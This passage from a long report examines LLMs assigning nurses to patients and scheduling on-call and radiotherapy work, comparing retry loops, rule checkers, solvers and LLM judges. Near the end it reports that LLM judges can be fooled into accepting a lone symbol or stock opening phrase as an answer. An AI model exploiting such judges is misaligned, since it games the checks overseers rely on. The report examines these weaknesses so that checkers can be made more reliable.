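If each try independently has a 52% chance of complying, the chance that all three fail is 0.48<sup>3</sup>, or 11%, so the loop should succeed 89% of the time. This is close to the observed 86.7%, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 52% comes from the same 15 runs, and 15 runs are too few to estimate either figure precisely.

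The study's summary table makes the model look more reliable than it was. Its overall row lists six retries for non-compliance and five timeouts, but omits the six rejected schedules and nine timeouts from the two failed runs. Based on that row, 28 of 34 completed schedules complied (82%), but the correct figure for all 30 runs is 28 of 40 (70%).

The average times also leave out the failed runs. One of these produced nothing usable after seven timeouts, which alone took 58 minutes. Such a failure would be tolerable for a chief resident planning next month's calls, but not for a charge nurse with twenty minutes until the shift starts. A ward would need to limit the total time as well as the number of tries.

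The accepted schedules divided the work fairly evenly. On the Jain index, where 1 means everyone carries the same burden, they averaged 0.95 without backup and 0.94 with it. This is not very surprising, since several of the 14 rules limit how far trainees' workloads may differ.

### When the same request keeps failing

Tries are independent only if every request is about equally hard for the model. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96% of them. Ten tries actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

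The same could happen with rosters. Suppose each try has a 94% chance of complying in the easy half of months and a 10% chance in the hard half. The average is still 52%, but three tries produce a compliant roster in only 64% of months instead of 89%. Nearly all the failures are in the hard months, which are probably the ones with the most leave and the fewest staff.

Vivekanantha and colleagues' results don't show this pattern. The two failures came from different blocks, and every block had at least two successful runs. But the ten blocks they tested had typical staffing and leave, and they warn that more leave requests could change the results.

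### Radiotherapy appointments

A second clinical study reports even better compliance. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling*, had ChatGPT 5.4 schedule 1,400 simulated new patients over 260 working days. The model assigned each treatment session a time and one of three radiotherapy machines. The task matches patients with machines instead of nurses, but many of the rules have the same form. Some patients may use only certain machines, sessions on one machine can't overlap, no course of treatment may start on a Friday, and patients treated twice a day need at least six hours between sessions.

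The model worked one day at a time and couldn't run code or use a solver. Each prompt held the rules, the current calendar and the day's new patients, and a reply took about five minutes. The machines were busy for about 92% of their normal hours on average, so there was little slack. A Python program then checked the schedules, and people reviewed a random selection.

Zhang and colleagues scheduled the year three times with different soft rules. They first asked the model to keep each patient's sessions within the same hour of the day during a week. In the second version, they also asked it to keep patients on the same machine, and in the third they let it relax the one-hour preference where keeping it would leave a machine idle for more than 20 minutes. Every schedule they report met the hard rules, and about 99% of sessions met the one-hour preference. Asking the model to keep patients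 on the same machine cut the share of sessions that switched machine from 52.4% to 9.4%.

The model did not do this well at first. While developing the prompt, Zhang and colleagues found several recurring faults:

- It left out patients although there was room for them, so they told it to schedule everyone and confirm that nobody was missing.
- It put the second of two daily sessions so late that some fell after closing time, so they told it to place the first session early.
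- It left needless gaps and loaded some machines much more than others, so they asked for compact, balanced days.
- It followed some rules inconsistently when the prompt gave them only once, so they repeated the important ones.

This is also a loop of generating, checking and trying again, but people read the failures and rewrite the prompt for all later requests. Zhang and colleagues did this on a set of about 40 simulated days, separate from the 260 test days. That was good practice, because a prompt revised on the test days might have suited only those days.

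### Requests that can't be met

Unlike the benchmarks described earlier, the radiotherapy study tested infeasible requests. It used ten scenarios, each with several cases, such as a new patient due to start on a Friday or more new patients than starting slots. The model identified the conflict every time and suggested a remedy, such as moving the patient to the next valid day.

This is encouraging, but the conflicts were easy to find. The prompt contained instructions for handling them, and Zhang and colleagues' examples each break one rule or exceed one count. An infeasible request can be much harder to spot. Suppose P7 and P10 on the invented ward also need intravenous push drugs, and P10's acuity rises to 4. P3, P7 and P10 could then each go only to Ben, who can take at most two of them. No single patient causes the conflict, and the ward as a whole still has enough nurses and acuity points.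 The model would have to combine four rules to find the conflict, and the study doesn't show whether it could.

### Against a solver and a real clinic

Zhang and colleagues also scheduled the same simulated year with CP-SAT, a solver, and with a simpler program that inserted appointments one by one. Both also obeyed the hard rules, so the relevant comparison is how well each schedule met the preferences. The third version of the ChatGPT schedule ran into overtime on 1.2% of days, compared with 20.0% and 29.2% for two versions of the CP-SAT schedule.

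Finally, they replayed six weeks at a real clinic, with 2,043 appointments, and compared the results with the schedule that the clinic had used:

| Schedule | Idle minutes a day between appointments | Sessions that switched machine | Sessions within the preferred hour | Days with overtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's own | 466.2 | 5.6% | 86.7% | 20.0% |
| ChatGPT, similar times | 106.8 | 52.6% | 99.9% | 0% |
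| ChatGPT, similar times and same machine | 229.5 | 1.3% | 99.5% | 0% |
| ChatGPT, as above with shorter gaps | 130.3 | 7.7% | 99.5% | 0% |
| CP-SAT, balanced | 379.3 | 9.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| CP-SAT, early finish | 178.8 | 27.5% | 68.4% | 0% |

Neither comparison shows that an LLM schedules better than a solver or a person, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it does. They refined the ChatGPT prompt over many rounds but did not tune the solver thoroughly. They also judged all the schedules by the one-hour preference, which they stated outright in the prompt, while CP-SAT used a penalty for moving patients away from an earlier or preferred time. The overtime figures are also puzzling, because they list normal operating hours among the solver's hard rules.

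Scheduling was harder for the clinic's schedulers than in the programs' replay, which left out urgent cases, machine breakdowns and the phone calls needed to agree a time with a patient. Dealing with these may have caused some of the clinic's idle minutes.

### Why every radiotherapy schedule complied

Perfect compliance over a year of schedules is far better than any benchmark result, including the 3.7% that GPT-5.4 achieved in SCHEDBench without reasoning. Several differences could explain the gap. ChatGPT had about five minutes for each schedule and a prompt that specialists had refined. It also had an easier problem, since on most days it added only five to nine new patients to a calendar that already worked. It could use overtime when necessary, so it didn't have to break a rule on a crowded day.

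The way the study counted failures may be another reason. Zhang and colleagues write that they did not accept an output as a valid schedule if it was incomplete or unreadable or broke a hard rule. They don't report how many such outputs there were in the final test or what happened after one. If they asked again until a schedule passed, 100% compliance is true almost by definition, because it describes only the schedules that passed the checker. Vivekanantha and colleagues could have reported 28 compliant schedules out of 28 by the same method.

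The missing number matters to a hospital because the first-try success rate determines how long staff wait and, as shown below, how many errors go undetected. Three versions of a 260-day year make 780 daily schedules, and a model that complied 99% of the time would be expected to fail on about eight of them. Having no failures would be a remarkable result for the model, while eight failures that were all fixed by retrying would be a good result for the loop. Any study of this kind should report the number of tries, rejections and timeouts for every request, including the ones that failed.

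### Checking each step

A program can also check a model's actions one at a time. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes CareConnect, an assistant that uses GPT-4o to book medical appointments. To book or cancel an appointment, the model sends a structured command, and ordinary code checks the command before it reaches the database. The model then receives the result and continues, for up to ten cycles.

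In 680 invented scenarios, 94.8% of the model's 3,462 commands were correct. Hasan and colleagues report that the checks caught the rest before they could change the database. That is hard to reconcile with some of the failed scenarios, 11 of which involved phrases like "next Friday". If the model picks a free appointment on the wrong Friday, the command is still valid, so the checks could miss the error.

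CareConnect's 96.0% "safety compliance" is the share of 150 scenarios in which the assistant responded properly to an emergency or declined to give medical advice or a diagnosis. A fixed set of text patterns handles much of this by screening messages before the model sees them. The system still failed in six of the 150 scenarios, even though this filter always gives the same verdict on the same message.

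In staffing, checking each step works best for rules that a single step can break, such as R4 on chemotherapy. The finished assignment still needs its own check, because a series of allowed steps can leave a patient without a nurse, as happened to P3 in the earlier example.

### More tries, more accepted errors

Retrying has a hidden cost if the checker sometimes misses a violation. Suppose each try is compliant with probability *p*, and the checker accepts every compliant assignment but also passes a non-compliant one with probability *m*. On any try, the chance of accepting a good assignment is *p*, and the chance of accepting a bad one is (1 − *p*)*m*. The share of accepted assignments that are bad is therefore:

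(1 − *p*)*m* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

For the harder call schedules, *p* was 0.52. Nobody has measured *m* for that script, but if it were 0.02, the bad share would be 0.0096 / 0.5296, or 1.8%. The number of tries isn't in the formula. As Iyengar proves in a more general form, further tries bring more requests to an accepted answer, but they can't make the accepted answers any more reliable. For 1,000 requests with these values:

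| Tries allowed | Good assignment accepted | Bad assignment accepted | Handed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 10 | 470 |
| 3 | 880 | 16 | 104 |
| 10 | 981 | 18 | 1 |

Allowing ten tries instead of one nearly doubles the number of both good and bad assignments, and it leaves almost no cases for a person to handle from scratch.

With a weaker model, a much larger share of the accepted assignments are bad. With the same checker, the share is 0.2% if *p* is 0.9 but 15% if *p* is 0.1. The invented ward is an extreme case. Without R7, its checker passes only about one in 10,000 non-compliant assignments. But compliant assignments are so rare among random ones that if a program proposed assignments at random until one passed, 102 of every 820 accepted assignments (12%) would put P1 and P9 with the same nurse.

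The formula also treats misses as random, but an ordinary program misses the same violation every time. If the checker lacks R7 and the model tends to put P1 with P9, the ward could get that error every day. Wrong rejections can also do harm. With the faulty version of R3 from the previous section, the feedback would push the model to give P7 to Dev.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this problem on programming tasks. They had models write code until it passed a short set of tests, then used a much longer set to check whether the code was correct. The code that passed the short set was wrong more often when it came from weaker models. They then scored each right answer as a gain, each wrong answer that had passed as a loss, and no answer as zero. The best number of tries was often below ten, even if computing cost nothing.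 When the loss from a wrong answer was larger than the gain from a right one, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

A staffing checker with a test for every rule should miss far less than those short test sets did. But a wrong assignment can hurt a patient, while handing the case over takes a charge nurse some minutes of work she would have done anyway. Both affect where to set the limit, and a ward needs some estimate of *m* to set it sensibly. One way to get that estimate is to break rules on purpose, as described in the previous section.

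An assignment accepted after several tries is more likely to be bad, because the requests that need several tries tend to be the hard ones. In the earlier example of easy and hard months, with *m* still at 0.02, 1.8% of the schedules accepted on the first try are bad, compared with about 15% of those accepted on the third. Nearly all of the schedules accepted on the third try come from hard months, in which the model is usually wrong. The program should therefore show the number of tries next to the assignment, so that whoever approves it knows to read a third attempt more carefully than a first.

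## Letting a solver make the assignment

After ten failed tries, a ward still doesn't know whether a compliant assignment exists. A solver can search systematically and either find one or prove that none exists. In this setup, the LLM translates the ward's rules and requests into mathematics, and the solver assigns patients to staff.

### The invented ward in equations

For each nurse n and patient p, let x(n, p) be 1 if the nurse takes the patient and 0 if not. Four nurses and ten patients give 40 of these variables. Four of the ward's rules then read:

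- R1, for each patient p: x(Ana, p) + x(Ben, p) + x(Chloe, p) + x(Dev, p) = 1
- R2, for each nurse n: x(n, P1) + x(n, P2) + … + x(n, P10) ≤ 3
- R3, for each nurse n: 3x(n, P1) + 3x(n, P2) + 4x(n, P3) + 2x(n, P4) + 2x(n, P5) + x(n, P6) + 4x(n, P7) + 2x(n, P8) + 2x(n, P9) + x(n, P10) ≤ 8
- R7, for each nurse n: x(n, P1) + x(n, P9) ≤ 1

The multipliers in R3 are the acuity scores. R4, R5 and R6 forbid particular pairings, so they set ten of the variables to 0. R6, for example, becomes x(Dev, P3) = 0 and x(Dev, P4) = 0.

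A typical solver starts by working out what the rules imply. For example, R4 rules out Ben, Chloe and Dev for P1, so R1 forces x(Ana, P1) to be 1. When nothing more follows, the solver tries a value for one variable and works out the consequences. If that value leads to a broken rule, the solver goes back and tries the other value.

The solver can also look for the best assignment by some measure. To spread the work evenly, a programmer adds a number L, requires each nurse's total acuity to be at most L, and asks for the smallest possible L. The ten patients have 24 points between them, so L can't be lower than 6 with four nurses. This assignment reaches 6:

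| Nurse | Patients | Number | Total acuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | P1, P2 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | P3, P6, P10 | 3 | 6 |
| Chloe | P4, P8, P9 | 3 | 6 |
| Dev | P5, P7 | 2 | 6 |

### What the solver guarantees

If a working solver returns an assignment, that assignment obeys every rule in the equations. If it reports that none exists, it has ruled out every possibility. If it runs out of time, a valid assignment may or may not exist. When Sharma and Sharma used a solver to verify the reference answers for their scheduling problems, they gave it 10 or 20 seconds per problem and kept the published answer whenever the solver hadn't reached a result.

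These guarantees cover the equations, which may not match what the ward wants. Seven of the 718 compliant assignments give every nurse exactly 6 points, and all seven give P7 to Dev, the choice that a charge nurse might reject. The solver will always give P7 to Dev, because the equations allow it and the balance is better. If the charge nurse adds a rule against it, 70 assignments remain, and in all of them Ben has both P3 and P7.

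A proof that no assignment exists also depends on the equations. If someone types 2 instead of 3 as the limit in R2, the equations allow only eight places for ten patients, and the solver will correctly report that the request is infeasible.

A solver's choice can also be arbitrary. It may return a different one of the seven balanced assignments depending on the details of its search, which can include the order in which the program lists the nurses, so the ward still needs its own way of breaking ties.

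### When no assignment exists

Suppose Ben calls in sick and nobody replaces him. Adding up R1 over the ten patients shows that the x(n, p) must total 10, but adding up R2 over the three remaining nurses shows that this total can be at most 9. No assignment can satisfy both R1 and R2, whatever the other rules are.

R1 and R2 cannot both be satisfied, but dropping either one removes the conflict. Optimisation researchers call a minimal conflicting set like this an irreducible infeasible subsystem. Seeing this set is much more useful to a manager than seeing only the word "infeasible", because it shows that the ward is one place short and that no change to the chemotherapy or isolation rules will help.

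This request has a second conflict, which is harder to see. As explained earlier, only Ben can take P3, which follows from R1, R3, R4, R5 and R6. Without him, these five rules also form a minimal conflicting set, so a change that fixes only the shortage of places will leave P3 without a nurse:

| Change | Enough places? | Can P3 have a nurse? |
|---|---|---|
| Let one nurse take a fourth patient | Yes | No |
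| Call in another practical nurse | Yes | No |
| Move P6 to another ward | Yes | No |
| Move P3 to another ward | Yes | Yes |
| Call in an experienced registered nurse | Yes | Yes |

A simple way to find a minimal set is to remove the rules one at a time and run the solver after each removal. A removed rule stays out if the remaining rules are still impossible to satisfy, and goes back in otherwise. Removing rules in order from R7 to R1 finds the conflict between R1 and R2, while going from R1 to R7 finds the one about P3. The manager should therefore run the solver again after each fix, because another conflict may remain.

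Another approach is to let the solver leave patients unassigned, but as few as possible. Without Ben, it can place nine patients, and the one left unassigned has to be P1, P2 or P3. The charge nurse then knows which three patients to consider moving.

If Ben is back but Ana is sick and an uncertified nurse covers for her, as in the earlier example, there are enough places (twelve for ten patients) but no valid assignment. R4 sets x(n, P1) to 0 for every nurse on the ward, while R1 requires those variables to add up to 1. The same happens with P2. The conflict is between R1 and R4 alone, so calling in more nurses won't help unless one of them has the certificate.

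The solver only reports that the rules conflict. A person has to decide whether to break one, and some shouldn't be broken. A manager may be able to approve a fourth patient for one nurse, but she can't certify someone to give chemotherapy by changing a setting.

People who write optimisation problems can miss conflicts too. In *ASTOR*, a study of how well LLMs prepare problems for solvers, Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026) found 16 problems in existing test collections that were marked in their answer files as having a best solution, but with no value given for it. When they reran the solver, 14 of the problems turned out to have no solution. One required more production than the available labour hours allowed.

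### How well LLMs write the equations

The weak point of this approach is the translation from words into mathematics. Goel and colleagues tested several ways of doing this translation on 15 nurse rosters from a published collection. The hard rules included limits on working time and weekends, forbidden shift sequences and fixed days off. The nurses also had requests, which the collection weights with penalties of 1, 2 or 3 points. Goel and colleagues replaced these numbers with "slightly prefers", "prefers" and "strongly prefers", so the model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had to choose its own. In a separate test, the solver received the original penalties.

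One method had the model write the roster itself. In another, the model wrote a program for a commercial solver, either directly or after reasoning step by step in its answer. Two published methods, ORThought and Chain-of-Experts, used several requests to the model. ORThought lets the model repair a program that crashes, and Chain-of-Experts divides the work among expert roles. Goel and colleagues' own method, ASTOR, has the model fill in a fixed structure that lists the variables, the hard rules, the soft rules and their priorities. An ordinary program then checks this structure and converts it into code for the solver.

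| Method | Compliant, requests in words | Best possible score, requests in words | Compliant, with original numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the roster | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Model writes solver code | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Reasoning, then solver code | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| ORThought | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Chain-of-Experts | 15 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
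| ASTOR | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The same model was far more reliable when it described the problem for a solver than when it wrote the roster itself. The gap somewhat overstates how often the model broke rules, though, because in the test with requests in words, ten of its 15 attempts to write the roster directly produced no roster that could be scored. Three of the other five broke a rule.

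The methods that used a solver weren't perfect either. ASTOR complied on all 15 rosters in one test but only 12 in the other, although the hard rules were the same. There were too few rosters to conclude that supplying the numbers made it worse, but the difference shows that one clean set of results is no reason to stop checking. A ward would notice if a roster never arrived, but it might not notice one that broke a rule. It should therefore run its checker on the solver's output too, and ideally that checker should be written separately from the solver's equations.

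"Compliant" is also a weaker standard here than on a ward, because the collection treats minimum staffing as a soft rule, with a penalty of 100 points for each missing nurse. On average, even the fully compliant methods left about 5% of the required positions empty. Their scores were within a few points of the best possible, so they probably couldn't have filled many more. In California, where minimum staffing is a hard rule, the right response would often be to report that the request is infeasible.

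### Turning preferences into numbers

When the solver had the original numbers, every compliant roster also got the best possible score. So when the solver-based methods fell short of that score in the other test, it was mostly because of the numbers the model had chosen for phrases such as "strongly prefers". These shortfalls were small, at most 6 points, but a ward can avoid them by setting the numbers itself.

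Besides the numbers, the model has to choose how the solver combines the goals. Goel and colleagues give the example of Alice, who works 8-hour shifts, has Wednesday off and must work at least 16 hours in the week. She strongly prefers to work on Monday and Tuesday and slightly prefers to work on Thursday, while her manager wants to keep her hours down. Suppose the solver minimizes a total penalty, with 3 points for each strong preference it fails to meet, 1 for the slight one and 1 for each hour worked. Alice then works only Monday and Tuesday, because working Thursday would add 8 points for the hours and remove only 1 for the preference. If the solver instead satisfies the preferences in order of strength and uses the hours only to break ties, she works Thursday as well. The manager's request fits both versions, so the model has to guess which one is meant.

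A worse mistake is to treat a hard rule as a preference. In 180 travel-planning problems, ASTOR did this with 5 of 116 hard rules, and it treated 17 of 124 preferences as hard rules. The first kind of error did no damage in that test, but on a ward it could let the solver break a legal staffing ratio to satisfy a preference.

### Missing rules

Goel and colleagues also tested the methods on 435 problems, mostly from business and industry, that consisted almost entirely of hard rules. Solver code got the right answer on 82.1% and ASTOR on 81.8%, compared with 74.9% when the model solved the problem itself. The solver's advantage was much smaller than on the nurse rosters, and nearly one translation in five was still wrong.

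Of the wrong answers produced with solver code, 47 had a better value than the true best and 22 had a worse one. An answer can beat the true best only if the equations allow something that the real rules forbid, so the most common error was a missing rule. This error is also the easiest to overlook because the result looks so good.

Comparing values doesn't catch every missing rule. On the invented ward, the smallest possible L is 6 with or without R7. At 6 points each, Ana has only P1 and P2, so the isolation patient can't join them even without R7. A test that compared only the value of L would pass equations that lack R7, and the fault would show on some later day with different patients. The faulty and altered assignments used to test a checker can also test the equations, which should reject each of them.

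A stronger model helps more than a stricter format. On a sample of 45 problems with preferences, ASTOR got 80.0% right with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26.7% with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper model used without reasoning. Plain solver code got 80.0% and 44.4% right with the same models. Sharma and Sharma describe their own solver-code runs, in which GPT-5.4 improved so much, as limited and exploratory, so they only weakly support the nurse-roster results.

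### Leaving the mathematics to experts

The LLM can have an even smaller role. *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge* (Li, Zhang and Mak-Hau, 2025) describes SMILO, a system in which the LLM never writes an equation. Specialists first prepare a map of everything a given type of scheduling problem can contain, with a formula template for each part. The LLM matches each sentence of a request to the map and then answers narrow questions, such as how many people are needed in each period. An ordinary program puts the answers into the templates.

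Li and colleagues tested SMILO on 20 staffing problems using GPT-4o, now an old model. SMILO produced correct equations for 18 problems in each of five trials. When GPT-4o wrote all the equations itself, it averaged 42% correct with a detailed prompt and 39% with a short one. In one problem about police staffing, the short prompt led it to leave out shifts that run past midnight, a mistake that would make a night roster impossible.

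SMILO failed on the same two problems every time. In one, staff earned a $25 bonus for each weekend day, and GPT-4o gave a shift that covered both Saturday and Sunday $25 instead of $50. In the other, at least half the staff needed the weekend off, and GPT-4o counted the people whose shifts started on those days instead of the people who were off. Giving GPT-4o a list of each shift's rest days didn't fix the bonus error. But errors that recur every time are fairly easy to find, and because the LLM only supplied values, the researchers could trace each error to a particular answer.

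These results have some large limitations. Li and colleagues wrote both the templates and the test problems, which probably helped SMILO. SMILO decides how many people work each shift, so a ward would need new templates to assign nurses to patients. Every test problem had a solution, so the tests don't show how SMILO handles an infeasible request. When GPT-4o wrote the equations from the detailed prompt, 7 of its 100 attempts made a solvable problem infeasible. A manager who is told that no roster exists should therefore look at the conflicting rules before cancelling anyone's leave. If those rules include a limit that nobody set, the translation is probably wrong.

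### Asking people to confirm the rules

A charge nurse can't be expected to read equations, so she needs another way to spot a bad translation. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system that translates each hard rule into formal logic and then back into ordinary language. The user confirms the result, or deletes the rule and enters it again. An LLM, rather than a solver, then writes the plan, and a program tests it against the confirmed rules, but the confirmation step would work equally well before a solver.

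The translations needed this step. Lee and colleagues compared 36 of them with versions written by people and report an accuracy of 83.12%, which measures how similar the text was rather than how many rules were right. Many of the differences were harmless variations in wording, but some changed the meaning. For example, a rule that the cook must get a snack while cooking became a rule that the cook must get one at some point. The same error in staffing would turn "a senior nurse must be present during the night shift" into a rule that a senior nurse on the day shift could satisfy.

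Twelve everyday users tried four versions of the system on tasks such as planning a wedding. They rated the full version, with hard and soft rules, as more useful and satisfying than one with neither, and needed fewer corrections to their rules. However, six complained that the system had misread a hard rule or missed a violation. They were more forgiving about soft rules, but some considered a single missed hard rule unacceptable.

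Six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grants accountant, then used it on planning tasks from their own work. They relied mostly on hard rules, and many of these didn't fit the system's logic, which deals with the order of events. It had trouble with budgets and counts, such as "at least one faculty speaker". Staffing ratios and acuity caps are also numerical rules, so a ward would need a different formal language, such as the equations above.

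The professionals also struggled to remember all their rules, because they followed many of them without thinking. Checking that the entered rules were translated correctly can't reveal any that were left out.

Another weakness of U-Define's method is that an LLM also translates the logic back into ordinary language, and it may write what the rule ought to mean instead of what the logic encodes. Examples generated from the equations would be harder to get wrong. If a programmer coded R4 backwards, the program could show the charge nurse a consequence such as "Ana may not take P6," and she would see at once that this isn't what she meant. It could also show her a few complete assignments that the equations allow, including one that gives P7 to Dev.

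### The case for using the LLM alone

The best argument for letting an LLM make the assignment directly is that it is easy to adapt. Wards have different rules and change them often. A manager can add a sentence to a prompt in a minute, while changing a solver's equations has traditionally needed a specialist. In the on-call study, GPT-5.2 worked from fourteen local rules written in plain English rather than equations. An LLM can also take account of a remark like "P10 had a bad night", which doesn't match any of a solver's variables.

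The ward still has to do some of this work if it checks the result. Somebody had to code the on-call rules anyway, for the script that tested the schedules. A checker and a solver both need an exact statement of each rule, so a ward that writes the rules for a checker has already done much of the work for a solver. Changing a prompt also takes work. The radiotherapy researchers refined theirs over many rounds before it worked reliably.

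When an LLM makes the assignments, it can break a different rule every day. A solver's equations stay the same until someone changes them, so a ward can test them thoroughly once and then supply each day's patients and staff from its records. People make mistakes in equations too, as with the Turkish hospital's two-night limit, but those mistakes don't come back once someone corrects them.

Remarks that don't fit the solver's equations are difficult to handle. An LLM can turn some of them into facts that fit, for example by proposing that P10's acuity rise from 1 to 2. The charge nurse can accept or reject the change before the solver runs. Other remarks call for judgment about people, and for those she may do better to change the finished assignment herself and have the checker test her version.

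Asking an LLM directly may well be quicker for a single, unusual schedule that someone will check by hand. But a ward that divides its patients three times a day under the same rules benefits much more from writing the equations once.

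## Language models as checkers

Neither a checker nor a solver can object to an assignment that breaks no coded rule, such as one that gives P7 to Dev. An LLM can take in the policy, the handover notes and the assignment together, so a ward might want one to do the checking as well. There are three ways to set this up:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
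| Self-review | The rules, the ward's facts and the model's own assignment | A verdict, usually with a list of faults | Slips, such as a wrong total or a missing patient |
| Second-model judge | The same material, given to a different model | A verdict or score, with reasons | Slips, some of the first model's misreadings, and problems that no coded rule covers |
| Agreement or confidence | The same question, asked several times or with a request for a percentage | The share of matching answers, or the percentage | Points on which the model is close to guessing |

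All three can produce false acceptances. They can also produce false rejections, which means turning down an assignment that breaks no rule.

### Early tests of self-review

Self-review seems promising because an ordinary program can check an assignment much more easily than it can find one, but the same may not be true of an LLM. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In Game of 24, the task is to combine four given numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it is to colour each point in a network so that no two linked points match. The other two were Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, and a version of it with disguised names.

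Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose an answer and then review it in a new prompt. If GPT-4 found a fault, it tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, an ordinary program reviewed the answers and reported the first error. The researchers also measured how often GPT-4 misjudged an answer, using at least 500 proposed answers per task.

| Task | Solved in one try | Solved with self-review | Solved with a program reviewing | GPT-4's false acceptances | GPT-4's false rejections |
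|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Blocksworld, disguised | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Graph colouring is the task closest to ward work. If the points are patients and the colours are nurses, each link is a pair rule like R7. GPT-4 accepted only 30 of the 500 proposed colourings, and 25 of those were wrong. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, but rejecting every colouring would have been right 76.4% of the time. Its explanations often cited links that didn't exist. Results like these are one reason Kambhampati and colleagues leave acceptance to outside programs in LLM-Modulo.

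### Better prompts and reasoning models

Later work shows that self-review can help a good deal. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, on the same kind of Blocksworld puzzles. Self-review raised its success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%, not far below the 91.5% it reached when a program reviewed its answers. The gap was wider on puzzles with up to seven blocks, where it solved 79.5% with self-review and 92.7% with the program. Most of the remaining errors were wrong answers that the model had accepted as correct.

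The wording of the review prompt made a large difference. The prompt listed what each move requires and told the model to go through the plan move by move. Without the instruction to verify each action, the model solved 57.5% of the test puzzles, barely more than the 56.1% it solved before any review.

For a ward, this means it is better to tell the model to list each nurse's patients, copy their acuity scores and add them up than to ask it "Is this assignment compliant?" But the checker described earlier follows the same steps, and a program does them without mistakes.

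Reasoning models seem to gain less from a separate review. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine kinds of problem, including Sudoku and logic puzzles. Its main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a reviewer with GPT-4's Blocksworld error rates had judged the harder on-call schedules, of which 52% complied, about 83% of the schedules it accepted would have complied. That is a gain of 31 points, but the other 17% of accepted schedules would have broken a rule.

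The reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained little from self-review. Training the Qwen models to reason made them better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for two older model families. The remaining errors are presumably ones the model is bad at detecting. All the models were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models might behave differently.

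A newer model's reviews were also unreliable. In *As Expected?* (2026), Qwen3.6-Flash judged whether the results of its own actions matched its expectations. It agreed with human labels in 202 of 232 easy cases (87%) but only 44 of 68 hard ones (65%).

*When Verification Fails* (2026) reports that models checking scientific claims tended to test the most prominent condition and accept the claim even if it failed a less prominent one. A model that checked staffing assignments this way could confirm that every nurse on the ward has at most three patients but overlook that Ana has both P1 and P9.

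### A second model as judge

Lu and colleagues got better results when the reviewing model came from a different family than the model it reviewed. The more a reviewer's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more often it accepted wrong answers. A ward that uses an LLM reviewer should therefore choose one from another developer, though even that reviewer will be less independent than one might hope.

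LLM judges can accept a lot of bad work or reject a lot of good work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an LLM that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The judge in *PROBE* (2026), which checked whether AI agents had followed written policies, erred the other way. It flagged 159 of 207 cases as breaches, while people flagged 42. It missed only four of those 42 but also flagged 121 of the 165 cases that people considered fine, a false rejection rate of 73%. A charge nurse would soon stop reading warnings that were wrong so often.

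Judges can also be manipulated. In one experiment cited in *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3-70B accepted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer 80.6% of the time on average. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of these empty answers.

A good judge can still miss errors if its input is wrong. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a verifier that passed all 42 of its own tests but missed errors in use because the LLM it was checking had given it the wrong sub-problems. A judge should therefore get certificates and acuity scores from hospital records, as the checker does, not from the first model's summary.

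It helps to ask the judge for a specific fault instead of a general opinion. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the example of a conference schedule in which the same speaker has talks from 10:00 to 10:30 and from 10:15 to 10:45. Once someone points to those two entries, anyone can confirm the clash and reject the schedule. The judge's approval is harder to confirm, and therefore less useful than a complaint, because a few passed checks don't show that every requirement holds.

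### Why agreement is weak evidence

Collecting several verdicts on whether one assignment follows the rules is more useful than comparing whole assignments. The invented ward has 718 compliant assignments, so a model could give ten different answers and be right every time. If two verdicts on the same rule differ, at least one must be wrong, and somebody should check. Matching verdicts prove much less, because both could be wrong.

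Repetition helps with random slips. When Bohnet and colleagues took the majority of five reviews instead of just one, Gemini's success rate rose from 85.5% to 89.3%. But repetition doesn't help with a mistake the model makes every time. Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each graph-colouring problem 15 times and took the most common answer, which was right on 14% of problems, no better than the 16% from a single try. The models in the nurse-allocation audit also made the same choices between equal nurses in every run, even though those choices depended on who was Candidate A.

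A formula from survey statistics shows how little repeated answers can add. If *n* answers have errors with an average correlation of *r* (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide), they hold about as much information as this many independent answers:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, for rough numerical estimates, thirty answers from the same small model were typically worth 1.08 independent ones, while thirty from different models were worth only 1.65.

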